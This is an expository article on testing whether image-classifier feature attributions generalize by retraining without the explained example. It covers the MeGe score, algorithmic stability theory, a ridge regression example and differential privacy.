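# Leave-one-out stability of feature attributions as a test of whether an explanation is general

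## Feature attributions, retraining and leaving one example out

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. In image classification the parts are pixels, and the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. Suppose a network labels a photograph "panda" and the heatmap marks the dark patches around the animal's eyes, which seem a sensible reason for the label. Because the network was trained on this photograph, the heatmap might look different if the photograph had been left out of the training set. To check, researchers can remove the photograph, retrain the network from scratch and compute the photograph's heatmap again. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) uses the panda to illustrate this test. If the eye patches stand out both times, the explanation probably draws on many pictures of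 pandas and not on this one alone.

### Training sets, predictors and attributions

A training set $D$ is a collection of examples, each of which pairs an input $x$ with its correct label $y$. A learning algorithm $A$ turns a training set into a trained model, or predictor, $f = A(D)$, which gives any input a score for each class. An attribution method $\Phi$ takes a predictor and an input with $d$ features and returns $d$ numbers, $\Phi(f,x)$, where a higher number means a more important feature. Fel's definition doesn't bound the numbers or specify what "important" means, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they define importance.

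The explained example is the input whose prediction the attribution explains, here the panda photograph. A seen predictor, $A(D)$, was trained with the explained example in its training set, and an unseen predictor, $A(D \setminus \{(x,y)\})$, was trained without it. The removal effect is the change in the attribution, from $\Phi(A(D),x)$ to $\Phi(A(D \setminus \{(x,y)\}),x)$, caused by removing the example from the training set.

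Fel assumes a deterministic learning algorithm, one that always produces the same predictor from the same data. But ordinary neural-network training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different predictors, often with somewhat different heatmaps. If someone retrains once without the panda and the heatmap changes, that change combines the effect of removing the panda with this random variation, called training noise.

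### Seven ways to compute a heatmap

Fel and Vigouroux (2020) introduced the removal test in *Representativity & Consistency Measures for Deep Neural Network Explanations* and applied it to seven attribution methods in the final version of the paper. Below, $f_c(x)$ is the predictor's score for class $c$.

Saliency, the simplest of these methods, takes the absolute gradient $|\partial f_c(x)/\partial x_i|$, which measures how strongly a tiny change in pixel $i$ would move the class score. Raw gradient maps are noisy, so SmoothGrad averages the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the image (60 in these experiments). Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which gives a sharper map. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x_0$ to the image $x$ and multiplies the result by $x - x_0$.

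Fel and Vigouroux used an all-zero baseline. With this baseline, if zero stands for black, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients give every black pixel a score of zero, regardless of what the network computes from it. A panda's eye patches could determine the whole prediction and still be missing from the heatmap.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each showing where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the grid is 7 by 7, so a heatmap of 224 by 224 pixels is stretched from only 49 numbers. Grad-CAM++ extends the method by computing the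 weights from higher-order derivatives.

RISE needs no access to the inside of the network. It hides random parts of the photograph, runs the predictor on each masked copy and gives every pixel the average class score over the copies that left the pixel visible:

$$\Phi_i(f,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f_c(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\right]$$

where $m$ is the random mask and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Fel and Vigouroux used 4,000 masks for each image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 1,000 for each image from their other data sets.

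### Fidelity to one predictor

Fidelity is how well an attribution reflects what the predictor computes, regardless of whether the heatmap looks right to a person. Fel gives the example of a model that recognizes cats by the grass around them. A faithful heatmap for that model highlights the grass.

To measure fidelity, Fel and Vigouroux adopted a correlation called μF, which Umang Bhatt and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Pick a random subset $S$ of $k$ features and add up their attribution scores to get a sum $a(S)$. Then set those features to a baseline value, which turns the input $x$ into an altered input $x^{S}$, and record how far the predictor's output falls: $\Delta(S) = f(x) - f(x^{S})$. After many subsets, correlate the sums with the falls:

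$$\mu F = \underset{|S|=k}{\mathrm{Corr}}\big(a(S),\; \Delta(S)\big)$$

A value near 1 means that the features with high scores are the ones whose removal worsens the prediction. Fel and Vigouroux let $S$ cover 15% of the image, used zero as the baseline and averaged the result over 10,000 test images. The baseline is a weakness of the measure because it may favor attribution methods that use the same baseline internally.

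High μF shows that a heatmap describes the predictor, but not where the predictor got its strategy. For example, let $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ be a linear predictor, and let the attribution be the signed gradient times the input, so that feature $i$ scores $w_i x_i$. Setting the features in $S$ to zero lowers the output by exactly $\sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i$, which is also the sum of their scores. The correlation is therefore 1 for any weights for which these sums vary, including weights that came from random labels or from a single unusual photograph.

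The removal test still depends on fidelity. If neither heatmap reflects its predictor, their agreement is weak evidence about what the two predictors have in common. Fel and Vigouroux therefore treat the fidelity score as a kind of confidence bound on any other measurement made from the heatmaps.

### Moving the input, or moving the training data

In the literature on explanations, "stability" most often refers to small changes in the input. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola argued in 2018 that "similar inputs should lead to similar explanations" and turned the idea into a number. For all inputs $z$ in a small neighborhood $N_x$ of $x$, compare the change in the attribution with the change in the input, and keep the worst case:

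$$\max_{z \in N_x} \frac{\|\Phi(f,x) - \Phi(f,z)\|}{\|x - z\|}$$

Despite the name, a large value means an unstable explanation. The ratio is a local Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast the explanation can change as the input changes.

In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) objected that this measure assumes the predictor behaves alike on similar inputs, which it may not. In a toy example with a small neural network, they perturbed data points too slightly to change the predicted class, yet some of the points' representations inside the network moved far away and resembled those of the other class. A faithful explanation should change in such a case. Their relative versions of the measure divide the percentage change in the attribution by the relative change in the input, the relative change in the network's internal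 representation, or the change in its raw output scores. On tabular data about credit, bail and income, none of the methods they tried was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on average under the versions that take the predictor's behavior into account.

All of these measures alter the input to a fixed predictor, whereas the removal test explains the same photograph after retraining the predictor without it. The two kinds of test can easily disagree. A network that has memorized the panda photograph might produce the same heatmap for every slightly altered copy, and so score well on input stability, while the network trained without the photograph produces a quite different one. Fel and Vigouroux pointed out in 2020 that an overfitted model can give explanations that are faithful and stable yet specific to one input.

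The removal test borrows from algorithmic stability, an older idea in statistical learning theory. A learning algorithm is stable in this sense if its output changes little when one training example changes. Fel warns that this is unrelated to the stability of explanations under small changes to the input.

More recently, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, used "stable" in another sense, for a method whose ranking of features stays the same when it is run again. They study methods that involve chance, such as LIME, which fits a simple model to randomly perturbed versions of the input, and SHAP, which in practice often estimates each feature's contribution by sampling. They ran each method 50 times on the same input and measured how much the score distributions of different features overlapped. An attribution is "$k$-stable"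 if $k$ is the largest number of top-ranked features whose distributions stay clearly apart. The input and predictor stay fixed throughout, with no retraining. Their review of earlier stability research covers perturbed inputs and altered attributions but not retraining without an example, which suggests that the training-data sense of the word is still a minority use.

This run-to-run variation also matters for the removal test. RISE and SmoothGrad draw random samples, so two heatmaps from the same predictor can differ slightly, and this difference adds to training noise.

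Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" in another sense. They treat an explanation as a selection of features, give the predictor only those features and check whether the prediction stays the same when they add a few more. In one of their examples, an image classifier recognizes a loggerhead sea turtle from the features that LIME selected, but adding three more features changes the prediction to "coral reef". An explanation is "hard stable" up to a given number of added features if no such addition changes the prediction. "Soft stability" is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. Both measures test for changes in the prediction, whereas the removal test compares attributions.

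So a paper that reports "stable attributions" may have tested any of these properties, and a good result on one is not evidence about the others unless someone has shown that they are connected.

### Leaving out an example is not leaving out a feature

"Leave-one-out" is ambiguous as well. Besides dropping one example from the training set, it can mean dropping one feature from the input, which is a way of computing an attribution in the first place. The Occlusion method does this. It sets feature $i$ to a baseline value $x_0$ and takes the fall in the predictor's output as the feature's score:

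$$\Phi_i(f,x) = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = x_0]})$$

In practice, Occlusion covers patches of an image rather than single pixels to save computation. For the panda, someone would gray out the left eye patch, run the same network again and measure how far the panda score drops. This shows whether the network relies on the patch to recognize this photograph, but not whether it would have learned about the patch without this photograph in its training data.

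The leave-one-out test and ROAR, a benchmark by Sara Hooker and colleagues, both retrain the model. ROAR tests the fidelity of an attribution method by deleting the pixels that the method ranks as important and then training the classifier again. Without retraining, accuracy could fall merely because the classifier was not trained on images with blanked-out pixels. ROAR removes pixels but keeps every photograph, whereas the leave-one-out test removes a whole example.

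Covering one patch takes a fraction of a second because it only requires running an existing network once more, while leaving out one photograph requires a complete training run. CIFAR-10, a common test collection of small color images, has 60,000 images, so leaving out each in turn would take 60,000 training runs. Fel and Vigouroux instead used a coarser version, training five predictors, each without a fifth of the data.

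### Where the proposal came from

Fel starts from five major properties of explanations, credited to a 2019 survey of interpretability research by Diogo Carvalho and colleagues: fidelity, stability, comprehensibility, generalizability and consistency. Fidelity and stability already had numerical measures, but in Fel's account generalizability and consistency lacked even a practical definition.

Fel and Vigouroux tried to supply both in 2020. They called generalizability "representativity" at the time and defined it almost circularly, as the generalizability of the explanations, the extent to which they are representative of the model. Their main contribution was the procedure, which they described as cross-validation on explanations, after the standard practice of judging a model on data held back from its training. Rémi Cadène and Thomas Serre joined as authors for the version that appeared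 at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2022. By then "representativity" had become "generalizability", and the new title, which began *How Good is your Explanation?*, included the phrase "algorithmic stability measures". The paper offers two scores. Mean generalizability (MeGe) is high when predictors that were trained on an example and predictors that weren't give similar attributions for it. Relative consistency (ReCo) is high when attributions differ more between predictors that contradict each other than between predictors that agree.

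Fel's thesis, defended in July 2024 and put online in 2025, restates the two scores but presents them mainly as a way to find models with better explanations, so they test the predictor as much as the attribution method. The same chapter reports trials with human users, in which heatmaps helped people spot a model's biases in simple cases but were of little use in complicated ones.

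## Why removing the explained example could reveal a general pattern

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, base the removal test on the idea that a representative explanation "holds for a large number of samples". They begin by explaining why counting those samples, the direct way to check this, doesn't work.

### From counting photographs to removing one

Suppose someone has heatmaps for a thousand correctly classified pandas and wants to know how many show the same evidence as the first. Comparing them pixel by pixel would miss some matches and produce false ones. Pandas appear at different places, sizes and angles, so the eye patches may light up the top left of one heatmap and the bottom right of another. The distance between these heatmaps is large even though the network used the same evidence. Two other heatmaps may be a small distance apart because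 both light up the center, but one highlights an eye patch and the other a bamboo stalk.

Fel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only heatmaps of the same photograph. The animal's position is then fixed, so any difference must come from the predictors or from chance in the attribution method. Comparing two predictors that were both trained on the photograph would be of little use, because they may agree trivially, especially if they have overfitted. For example, both could have memorized the same scratch in the corner of the picture. So at least one of the two must have been trained without the photograph.

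Suppose the seen predictor relies on the eye patches, which it learned about from thousands of panda photographs. Removing one photograph leaves thousands, so the unseen predictor should also learn about eye patches and use them on this photograph. Now suppose the seen predictor relies on a scratch that appears in no other photograph. The unseen predictor's training data contained no example linking the scratch to the label "panda", so it should not have learned to give the scratch weight, and the heatmap should change. Fel and colleagues therefore conclude that a small distance between the heatmaps "suggests that the explanations receive support from several samples". They draw this conclusion only when both predictors classify the photograph correctly.

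A heatmap's stability after retraining suggests, but does not prove, what kind of evidence the network used. Evidence shared across photographs usually gives a stable heatmap, but a network may be able to recognize pandas by either their eyes or their ears, and a retrained copy may use the ears where the original used the eyes. Evidence from a single photograph usually gives an unstable heatmap, but the heatmap can remain stable for unrelated reasons, for instance because the attribution method mostly traces the outlines in the picture.

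The more common these exceptions are, the weaker the evidence a stable heatmap provides that an explanation is general. Suppose 90% of general explanations stay stable when the example is removed, and 30% of other explanations do too. Stability then triples the odds that an explanation is general. If the second figure were 80%, stability would raise the odds by only an eighth.

"Several samples" is also fewer than the large number that Fel and colleagues started from. A pattern based on three photographs might survive the removal of one. The test never compares different pandas, so it can't directly show that their heatmaps point to the same evidence, although Fel and colleagues claim in the paper's opening illustration that stability "ensures" this. In the thesis, Fel uses the same illustration but makes the weaker claim that stability "indicates that the explanations are drawn from multiple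 points".

### A linear model with four examples

In one simple kind of model, algebra gives the removal effect exactly. Ridge regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features, $f(x) = w^\top x$, and chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$, and the correct values form a vector $y$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $Gw = X^\top y$, where $G = X^\top X + \lambda I$ and $I$ is the identity matrix.

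Now take out one example, with input $x$ and correct value $y_x$. This subtracts $xx^\top$ from $G$ and $y_x x$ from $X^\top y$, so the new weights $w_-$ satisfy

$$(G - xx^\top)\, w_- = X^\top y - y_x x$$

Moving the $xx^\top$ term to the right-hand side gives

$$G w_- = X^\top y - x\,(y_x - x^\top w_-) = G w - x e$$

where $e = y_x - x^\top w_-$ is the left-out error, the error that the unseen predictor makes on the example. It follows that

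$$w - w_- = G^{-1} x \, e$$

The gradient of a linear predictor is simply its weights, so this is also the removal effect for a plain gradient attribution.

For a small case, set $\lambda = 1$ and use four training examples with two features each. Three of them are identical, with $x = (1,0)$ and correct value 1. The fourth has $x = (1,1)$ and correct value 3, and it is the only one in which the second feature is present. Then

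$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With these weights, the attribution for the fourth example gives both features a score of 1. Removing that example changes the weights to $(0.75, 0)$. The attribution to the second feature drops to zero because the remaining training examples provide no information about that feature's effect. The formula gives the same result. The unseen predictor outputs 0.75 for the fourth example instead of 3, so the left-out error is 2.25, and $G^{-1}x = (1/9, 4/9)$. Their product is $(0.25, 1)$, the difference between the two sets of weights.

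Removing one of the three identical examples leaves the weights at $(1,1)$, so the unseen predictor still outputs exactly 1 for $(1,0)$ and the left-out error is zero. The error is exactly zero only because the fourth example happens to pull the first weight up to 1. If the fourth example were already gone, removing one of the three would lower the first weight only modestly, from 0.75 to 0.67.

So in ridge regression, removing an example changes its explanation in proportion to the model's error on that example when trained without it. The factor $G^{-1}x$ depends on the rest of the data and tends to be large for features that few other examples contain.

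Adding more copies of the fourth example while keeping the three $(1,0)$ examples in the training set shows how the effect depends on the number of supporting examples. The argument about pandas relies on this dependence.

| Copies of the $(1,1)$ example | Second weight, all copies | Second weight, one copy removed | Left-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.286 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
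| 5 | 1.552 | 1.500 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.667 | 1.653 | 0.18 |

With a single copy, removal eliminates the attribution to the second feature. With two copies, removal reduces the attribution by 22%, and with ten, by less than 1%. The size of the change therefore partly indicates how many examples support a piece of evidence, at least in a model this simple with correct, noise-free values. But two copies preserve most of the attribution, so someone who checks only whether the heatmap "survived" would not distinguish two copies from ten.

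The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces the statistical practice of deleting cases to see what changes to a 1982 book by Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics. The survey defines leave-one-out influence as the change in a model's loss on a test example when one training example is removed. If the test example is the removed example itself, the squared error in the four-example model rises from 1 to about 5.06. This increase shows that the prediction depended on having seen the example, but not which feature lost its support. The change in the attribution shows that it was mainly the second feature, whose weight falls by 1, while the first feature's weight falls by only 0.25.

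The formula also means that, in ridge regression, the left-out error and the rest of the data determine the attribution change. The removal test's heatmaps break that change down by feature but add no independent evidence about whether the model depended on the example. In a deep network, the gradient varies from input to input and no such formula ties it to the left-out error, so heatmaps could carry more information or more noise there.

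### What algorithmic stability guarantees

Fel and colleagues take their idea of algorithmic stability from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. Let $\ell(f,z)$ be the loss of predictor $f$ on an example $z$, a number that measures how bad the prediction is. A learning algorithm $A$ has uniform stability $\beta$ if, for every training set $D$ of $n$ examples and every example $z_i$ in it,

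$$\sup_{z} \left| \ell(A(D), z) - \ell(A(D \setminus \{z_i\}), z) \right| \le \beta$$

In words, removing any one training example changes the loss on any input by at most $\beta$. This is a worst-case condition, so it must hold for every training set and every input, including inputs unlike anything in the data.

The reward for meeting it is a limit on overfitting. Let $R$ be the expected loss on new examples and $R_{\mathrm{emp}}$ the average loss on the training set, and let the loss lie between 0 and $M$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random choice of training set,

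$$R \le R_{\mathrm{emp}} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

In the proof, the gap $R - R_{\mathrm{emp}}$ is a random quantity that depends on all the training examples. With stability, replacing one example changes the gap by at most $4\beta + M/n$. A quantity that depends on many independent examples, and only a little on each, is rarely far from its average. Stability also keeps the average gap below $2\beta$.

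With 10,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1/n$, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 0.06. With $\beta = 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01, the formula allows a gap of about 4.9, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) points out this problem for stability of this order. In *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, Feldman and Vondrák (2019) attributed it to an extra factor of $\sqrt{n}$ in the 2002 bound and largely removed that factor. Their work makes the theory useful for less stable algorithms, but it still concerns only loss.

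Uniform stability isn't the closest relative of the removal test. Bousquet and Elisseeff also define pointwise hypothesis stability, which is the average change in loss on the removed example itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_D \left| \ell(A(D), z_i) - \ell(A(D \setminus \{z_i\}), z_i) \right| \le \beta_2$$

Replacing the two losses with two heatmaps of $z_i$, and the absolute difference with a distance between heatmaps, gives the average removal effect. For losses, this weaker condition still limits overfitting, but less tightly. With the same 10,000 examples and $\beta_2 = 1/n$, the permitted gap is about 0.11 instead of 0.06.

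Removing a training example can affect the prediction for that example much more than predictions for new ones. The nearest-neighbor rule, which Bousquet and Elisseeff discuss, gives a new photograph the label of the most similar photograph in the training set. Removing one of the $n$ training photographs at random changes the prediction for a new photograph with probability at most $1/n$, so the rule looks very stable. But its prediction for a training photograph comes entirely from that photograph, since nothing is more similar to it than itself. An average over new inputs would miss this dependence, so the removal test is right to measure the change at the explained example.

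Two limits on the theory matter for image classifiers. If the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, then $\beta$ can only be 0 or 1, because a changed label for even one possible input makes it 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use real-valued scores, and call an algorithm classification-stable when removing an example changes the score of every input by at most $\beta$. They also warn that their method doesn't suit algorithms that simply minimize the training error. A stable algorithm has to accept some training errors in exchange for a simpler function. Large networks that fit almost every training photograph are close to simply minimizing the training error.

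For linear models the theory does reach explanations. To show that the loss is stable, Bousquet and Elisseeff first bound the change in the learned function, and for a linear predictor this amounts to a bound on the weights:

$$\|w - w_-\| \le \frac{\kappa \sigma}{2 \lambda' n}$$

where $\kappa$ is the greatest length of an input vector, $\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the loss and $\lambda'$ is the penalty relative to the average loss (so $\lambda' = \lambda/n$ in the notation of the four-example model). If $\lambda'$ stays fixed while the data set grows, the largest possible removal effect shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. This works because the weights are both the function and its explanation. In a network they come apart.

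### Two classifiers with the same labels and unrelated gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved how far apart they can be. Take any binary classifier, which outputs $+1$ where its score $h(x)$ is positive and $-1$ where it is negative. Take also any unrelated function $u$, as long as it is continuous, bounded above and below, and differentiable piece by piece. For any $\epsilon > 0$ there is another classifier, with score $\hat{h}$, that outputs the same label as the first on every input and satisfies

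$$\nabla \hat{h}(x) = \nabla u(x)$$

at every point further than $\epsilon/2$ from the decision boundary, the border between the two labels. Since $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes, the gradients can be whatever one likes almost everywhere.

The proof constructs $\hat{h}$ from $u$. Where the original label is $+1$, it shifts $u$ up by a constant so that it is positive everywhere in that region, and where the label is $-1$, it shifts $u$ down so that it is negative everywhere. These shifts don't change the gradient. The shifted pieces don't meet at the boundary, so the construction scales them smoothly down to zero within $\epsilon/2$ of it.

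For example, suppose a classifier with two features has score $h(x) = x_1$, and the label is $+1$ when $x_1 > 0$ and $-1$ when $x_1 < 0$. The gradient is $(1,0)$, so a gradient heatmap correctly attributes the score to the first feature. Now let $u(x) = \sin x_2$, which is unrelated to the label. Outside a thin strip around $x_1 = 0$, the new score is $\sin x_2 + 1.1$ on the positive side and $\sin x_2 - 1.1$ on the negative side. Its sign is always correct, but outside the strip its gradient is $(0, \cos x_2)$, so the heatmap attributes the score entirely to the second feature.

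Suppose one of these predictors is the seen predictor in the removal test and the other is the unseen predictor. They agree on every label, but their heatmaps have nothing in common. If the loss counts only wrong labels, the change in loss is zero, so a bound on such a loss cannot imply a bound on gradients.

One might hope that comparing scores would close the gap, since the two scores in this example are far from equal. It doesn't. Add a fine ripple to any predictor:

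$$f'(x) = f(x) + 0.001 \sin(1000\, x_2)$$

The score never changes by more than 0.001, but the second component of the gradient changes by $\cos(1000\, x_2)$, which can be as large as 1. Even an algorithm with excellent classification stability could therefore produce very different gradient heatmaps with and without an example. To rule this out, we would need a limit on how fast the gradient can vary, which stability theory doesn't provide.

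The theorem shows what is possible, but not what training produces. A learning algorithm might never arrive at anything like the sine function. If seen and unseen networks differed only in harmless ways, Fel and colleagues' argument would hold in practice even without a proof. However, Black and colleagues found markedly different gradients in networks whose training data differed by a single example.

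The theorem also weakens only one of the two conclusions that someone might draw from the removal test. It makes an unstable heatmap weaker evidence that the network relied on something peculiar to one photograph, because a gradient can change while every label, and perhaps the reason for it, stays the same. A stable heatmap is still informative, because if gradients can differ almost everywhere but two separately trained networks agree on them, something must have caused the agreement, and the shared training data are an obvious candidate.

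### Attributions that work by hiding features

The ripple has much less effect on methods that hide parts of the input, such as Occlusion. An Occlusion score is the difference between two outputs, so if no output changes by more than 0.001, the score can't change by more than 0.002.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a general version of this. ("Removal" here means removing features from the input, with the training set left alone.) For two predictors $f$ and $f'$ and an input with $d$ features,

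$$\|\Phi(f,x) - \Phi(f',x)\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\; \sup_{z} |f(z) - f'(z)|$$

when $\Phi$ is Occlusion or the Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates, which averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of other features. RISE has the smaller factor $\sqrt{d}$, because each of its scores is an average of outputs instead of a difference between them.

Combined with classification stability, this gives a guarantee about explanations, which the removal test lacks for gradients. If leaving out one example changes no score by more than $\beta$, then it changes no feature's Occlusion score by more than $2\beta$. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that a support vector machine without the usual offset term has $\beta \le \kappa^2/(2\lambda' n)$. Here $\kappa^2$ is an upper limit on the similarity that the machine assigns to an input and itself, which is 1 for many common choices of similarity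 function. With 10,000 training examples and $\lambda' = 0.01$, $\beta$ is at most 0.005. Removing one photograph from the training set then changes any pixel's Occlusion score by at most 0.01, on a scale where the machine is trained to give outputs of at least 1 in size.

These proofs need a convex problem with an explicit penalty, so they give no such number for a deep network. The supremum also runs over every possible input, which matters when Occlusion or RISE replaces pixels with a fixed value. The network is then run on images unlike any photograph, and two networks that agree on all realistic photographs can disagree on those. Lin and colleagues show that only disagreement on realistic inputs counts if the method instead fills in the hidden features with values that are plausible given the visible ones. Such values are harder to estimate, and the usual practice is still to fill in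 a fixed value or a random sample.

Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative, and for heatmaps the factor $\sqrt{d}$ shows why. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 224, so under the bound the total change could be 448 times the largest change in the output. No realistic pair of networks would come near that. The result still establishes a difference between attribution methods. For Occlusion, RISE and Shapley values, a large removal effect means that the two predictors produce different outputs somewhere, either on the photograph or on a masked version of it. For gradients, a large effect may occur even when the outputs are almost the same.

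### A guarantee for private training

One guarantee covers every attribution method, gradients included, but it applies to the distribution of heatmaps over many training runs and requires a special kind of training. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a data set. A randomized learning algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example and for any set $T$ of predictors,

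$$\Pr[A(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in T]$$

Someone who inspects the trained network can then learn very little about whether a particular record was in the data, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small.

Let $T$ be the set of all predictors whose heatmap for the panda photograph highlights the eye patches. The definition applies to every set of predictors, including $T$, so adding the photograph to the training set or removing it changes the probability of such a heatmap by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The photograph is still used to compute the heatmap, but in the same way whether or not the predictor was trained on it. The bound holds for any attribution method, whether or not the method is faithful.

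The strength of this guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1, so if half of the predictors trained without the photograph highlight the eye patches, between 45% and 55% of those trained with it do. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is about 2,981, so a heatmap that appears in one of 3,000 runs without the photograph could appear in 99% of the runs with it. Private training of neural networks usually satisfies only a looser version of the definition, which adds a small constant to the right-hand side.

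For small $\varepsilon$, we can use differential privacy to roughly count the examples that support a pattern, which is where Fel and colleagues started. Removing $k$ examples can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose 90% of training runs give a heatmap that highlights the eye patches, but only 1% would without a certain group of photographs. Then $e^{k\varepsilon}$ must be at least 90. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the group must contain at least 45 photographs, so a handful of panda photographs could not be responsible for the pattern, although a single photograph could be at $\varepsilon = 8$.

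None of this guarantees that two particular heatmaps will be similar. An algorithm that ignores its training data and tosses a coin to choose between two fixed networks satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$. Its output distribution is the same with or without the photograph, but a predictor trained with the photograph and one trained without it will still differ half the time. Any difference between their heatmaps is due to the coin toss.

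Comparing distributions also makes sense for ordinary training, which has no privacy guarantee. In *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) measure how far the distribution of a model's outputs shifts when a few examples are added to the training set. They use this shift to study memorization and leaks of training data, and they model the randomness of training mathematically instead of retraining repeatedly. They compare predictions, but the same comparison for heatmaps would be the natural way to define the effect of removing an example when training involves chance.

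Measuring such a shift by retraining can take a lot of computation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment with a small network on a data set about concrete, in which each retraining left out a single example. The outputs on a fixed test input varied so much between runs that their distributions looked nearly the same whichever example was missing. Removing an example did have an effect, but estimating it well took a very large number of runs.

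## The five-fold procedure and the mean generalizability score

Fel and colleagues call their five-predictor procedure a relaxed version of algorithmic stability. Each predictor's training data leaves out a different fifth of the dataset, so five training runs are enough to ensure that every example has a predictor that was not trained on it.

### From five predictors to two sets of distances

The procedure splits the training data $D$ at random into $k$ parts of equal size, called folds, $V_1, \dots, V_k$. Fel and colleagues use $k = 5$. For each fold they train one predictor on all the data outside it, $f_i = A(D \setminus V_i)$. Every example lies in exactly one fold, so one of the five predictors was trained without it and the other four with it.

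All five predictors then explain every example. If the panda photograph lies in fold 2, then $f_2$ is its unseen predictor and $f_1$, $f_3$, $f_4$ and $f_5$ are its seen predictors. The procedure compares the heatmap from $f_2$ with each of the other four. In general, for an example $x$ in fold $V_i$ and any other fold $j$, it computes

$$\delta_x^{(i,j)} = d\big(\Phi(f_i, x),\; \Phi(f_j, x)\big)$$

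where $d$ is a distance between heatmaps. A data set of 10,000 images gives 50,000 heatmaps and 40,000 distances. The heatmaps may well take longer than the training. With RISE at 1,000 masks per image, they require 50 million runs of a network.

The next step sorts the distances by whether the predictions were correct. If both predictors in a pair label the example correctly, the distance goes into the set $S^{=}$. If only one does, it goes into a second set, $S^{\neq}$, which the consistency score uses. If both are wrong, the procedure drops the pair. For example, if $f_5$ labels the panda as a bear and the other four predictors label it correctly, three of the photograph's distances go into $S^{=}$ and one goes into $S^{\neq}$.

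An image adds nothing to $S^{=}$ if the predictor that was not trained on it misclassifies it, even if all the others classify it correctly. This mostly excludes examples that a network gets right only by memorizing them, which biases the set toward stable heatmaps. The CIFAR-10 models were right on about 78% of test images, so roughly a fifth of the images would contribute nothing to $S^{=}$.

The procedure also assumes that the five predictors are about equally accurate. If one fold's training went badly, its heatmaps would differ from the others because the network is poor, and the distances would reflect both this and the effect of the missing data. Fel and colleagues guard against this by checking that the predictors have similar accuracy on the test set.

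### Turning distances into a score

Mean generalizability, or MeGe, is the average of the distances in $S^{=}$, turned around so that a higher number is better:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{|S^{=}|} \sum_{\delta \in S^{=}} \delta \right)^{-1}$$

With three distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the mean is 0.3 and MeGe is $1/1.3$, or about 0.77. If all the heatmaps were identical, the mean would be 0 and MeGe would be 1.

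The mean distance equals $1/\mathrm{MeGe} - 1$, so readers can recover it from a published score. This is worth doing before comparing two scores, because the same change in mean distance changes MeGe less when the score is low. A rise in the mean distance from 0 to 0.1 lowers MeGe by 0.09, while a rise from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers it by less than 0.03.

MeGe describes a learning algorithm, a data set and an attribution method together, so it doesn't answer the question about a single heatmap that motivated the removal test. Suppose nine heatmaps in ten hardly change, with a distance of 0.1, and the tenth changes completely, with a distance of 1. The mean distance is 0.19 and MeGe is 0.84. MeGe would be the same if every heatmap changed by 0.19, although some explanations depend heavily on the missing data only in the first case. The procedure does produce the distances needed to distinguish these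 cases, up to four for each photograph. These are a crude measure for one photograph, but a list of the photographs with the largest distances would come closer to answering the original question than the average does.

### Comparing heatmaps by rank

Everything now depends on the distance $d$. Fel and colleagues chose one based on Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and compares only their order. Rank the $n$ pixels of each heatmap from most to least important, and let $r_i$ be the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

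$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

and the distance is $d = 1 - |\rho|$.

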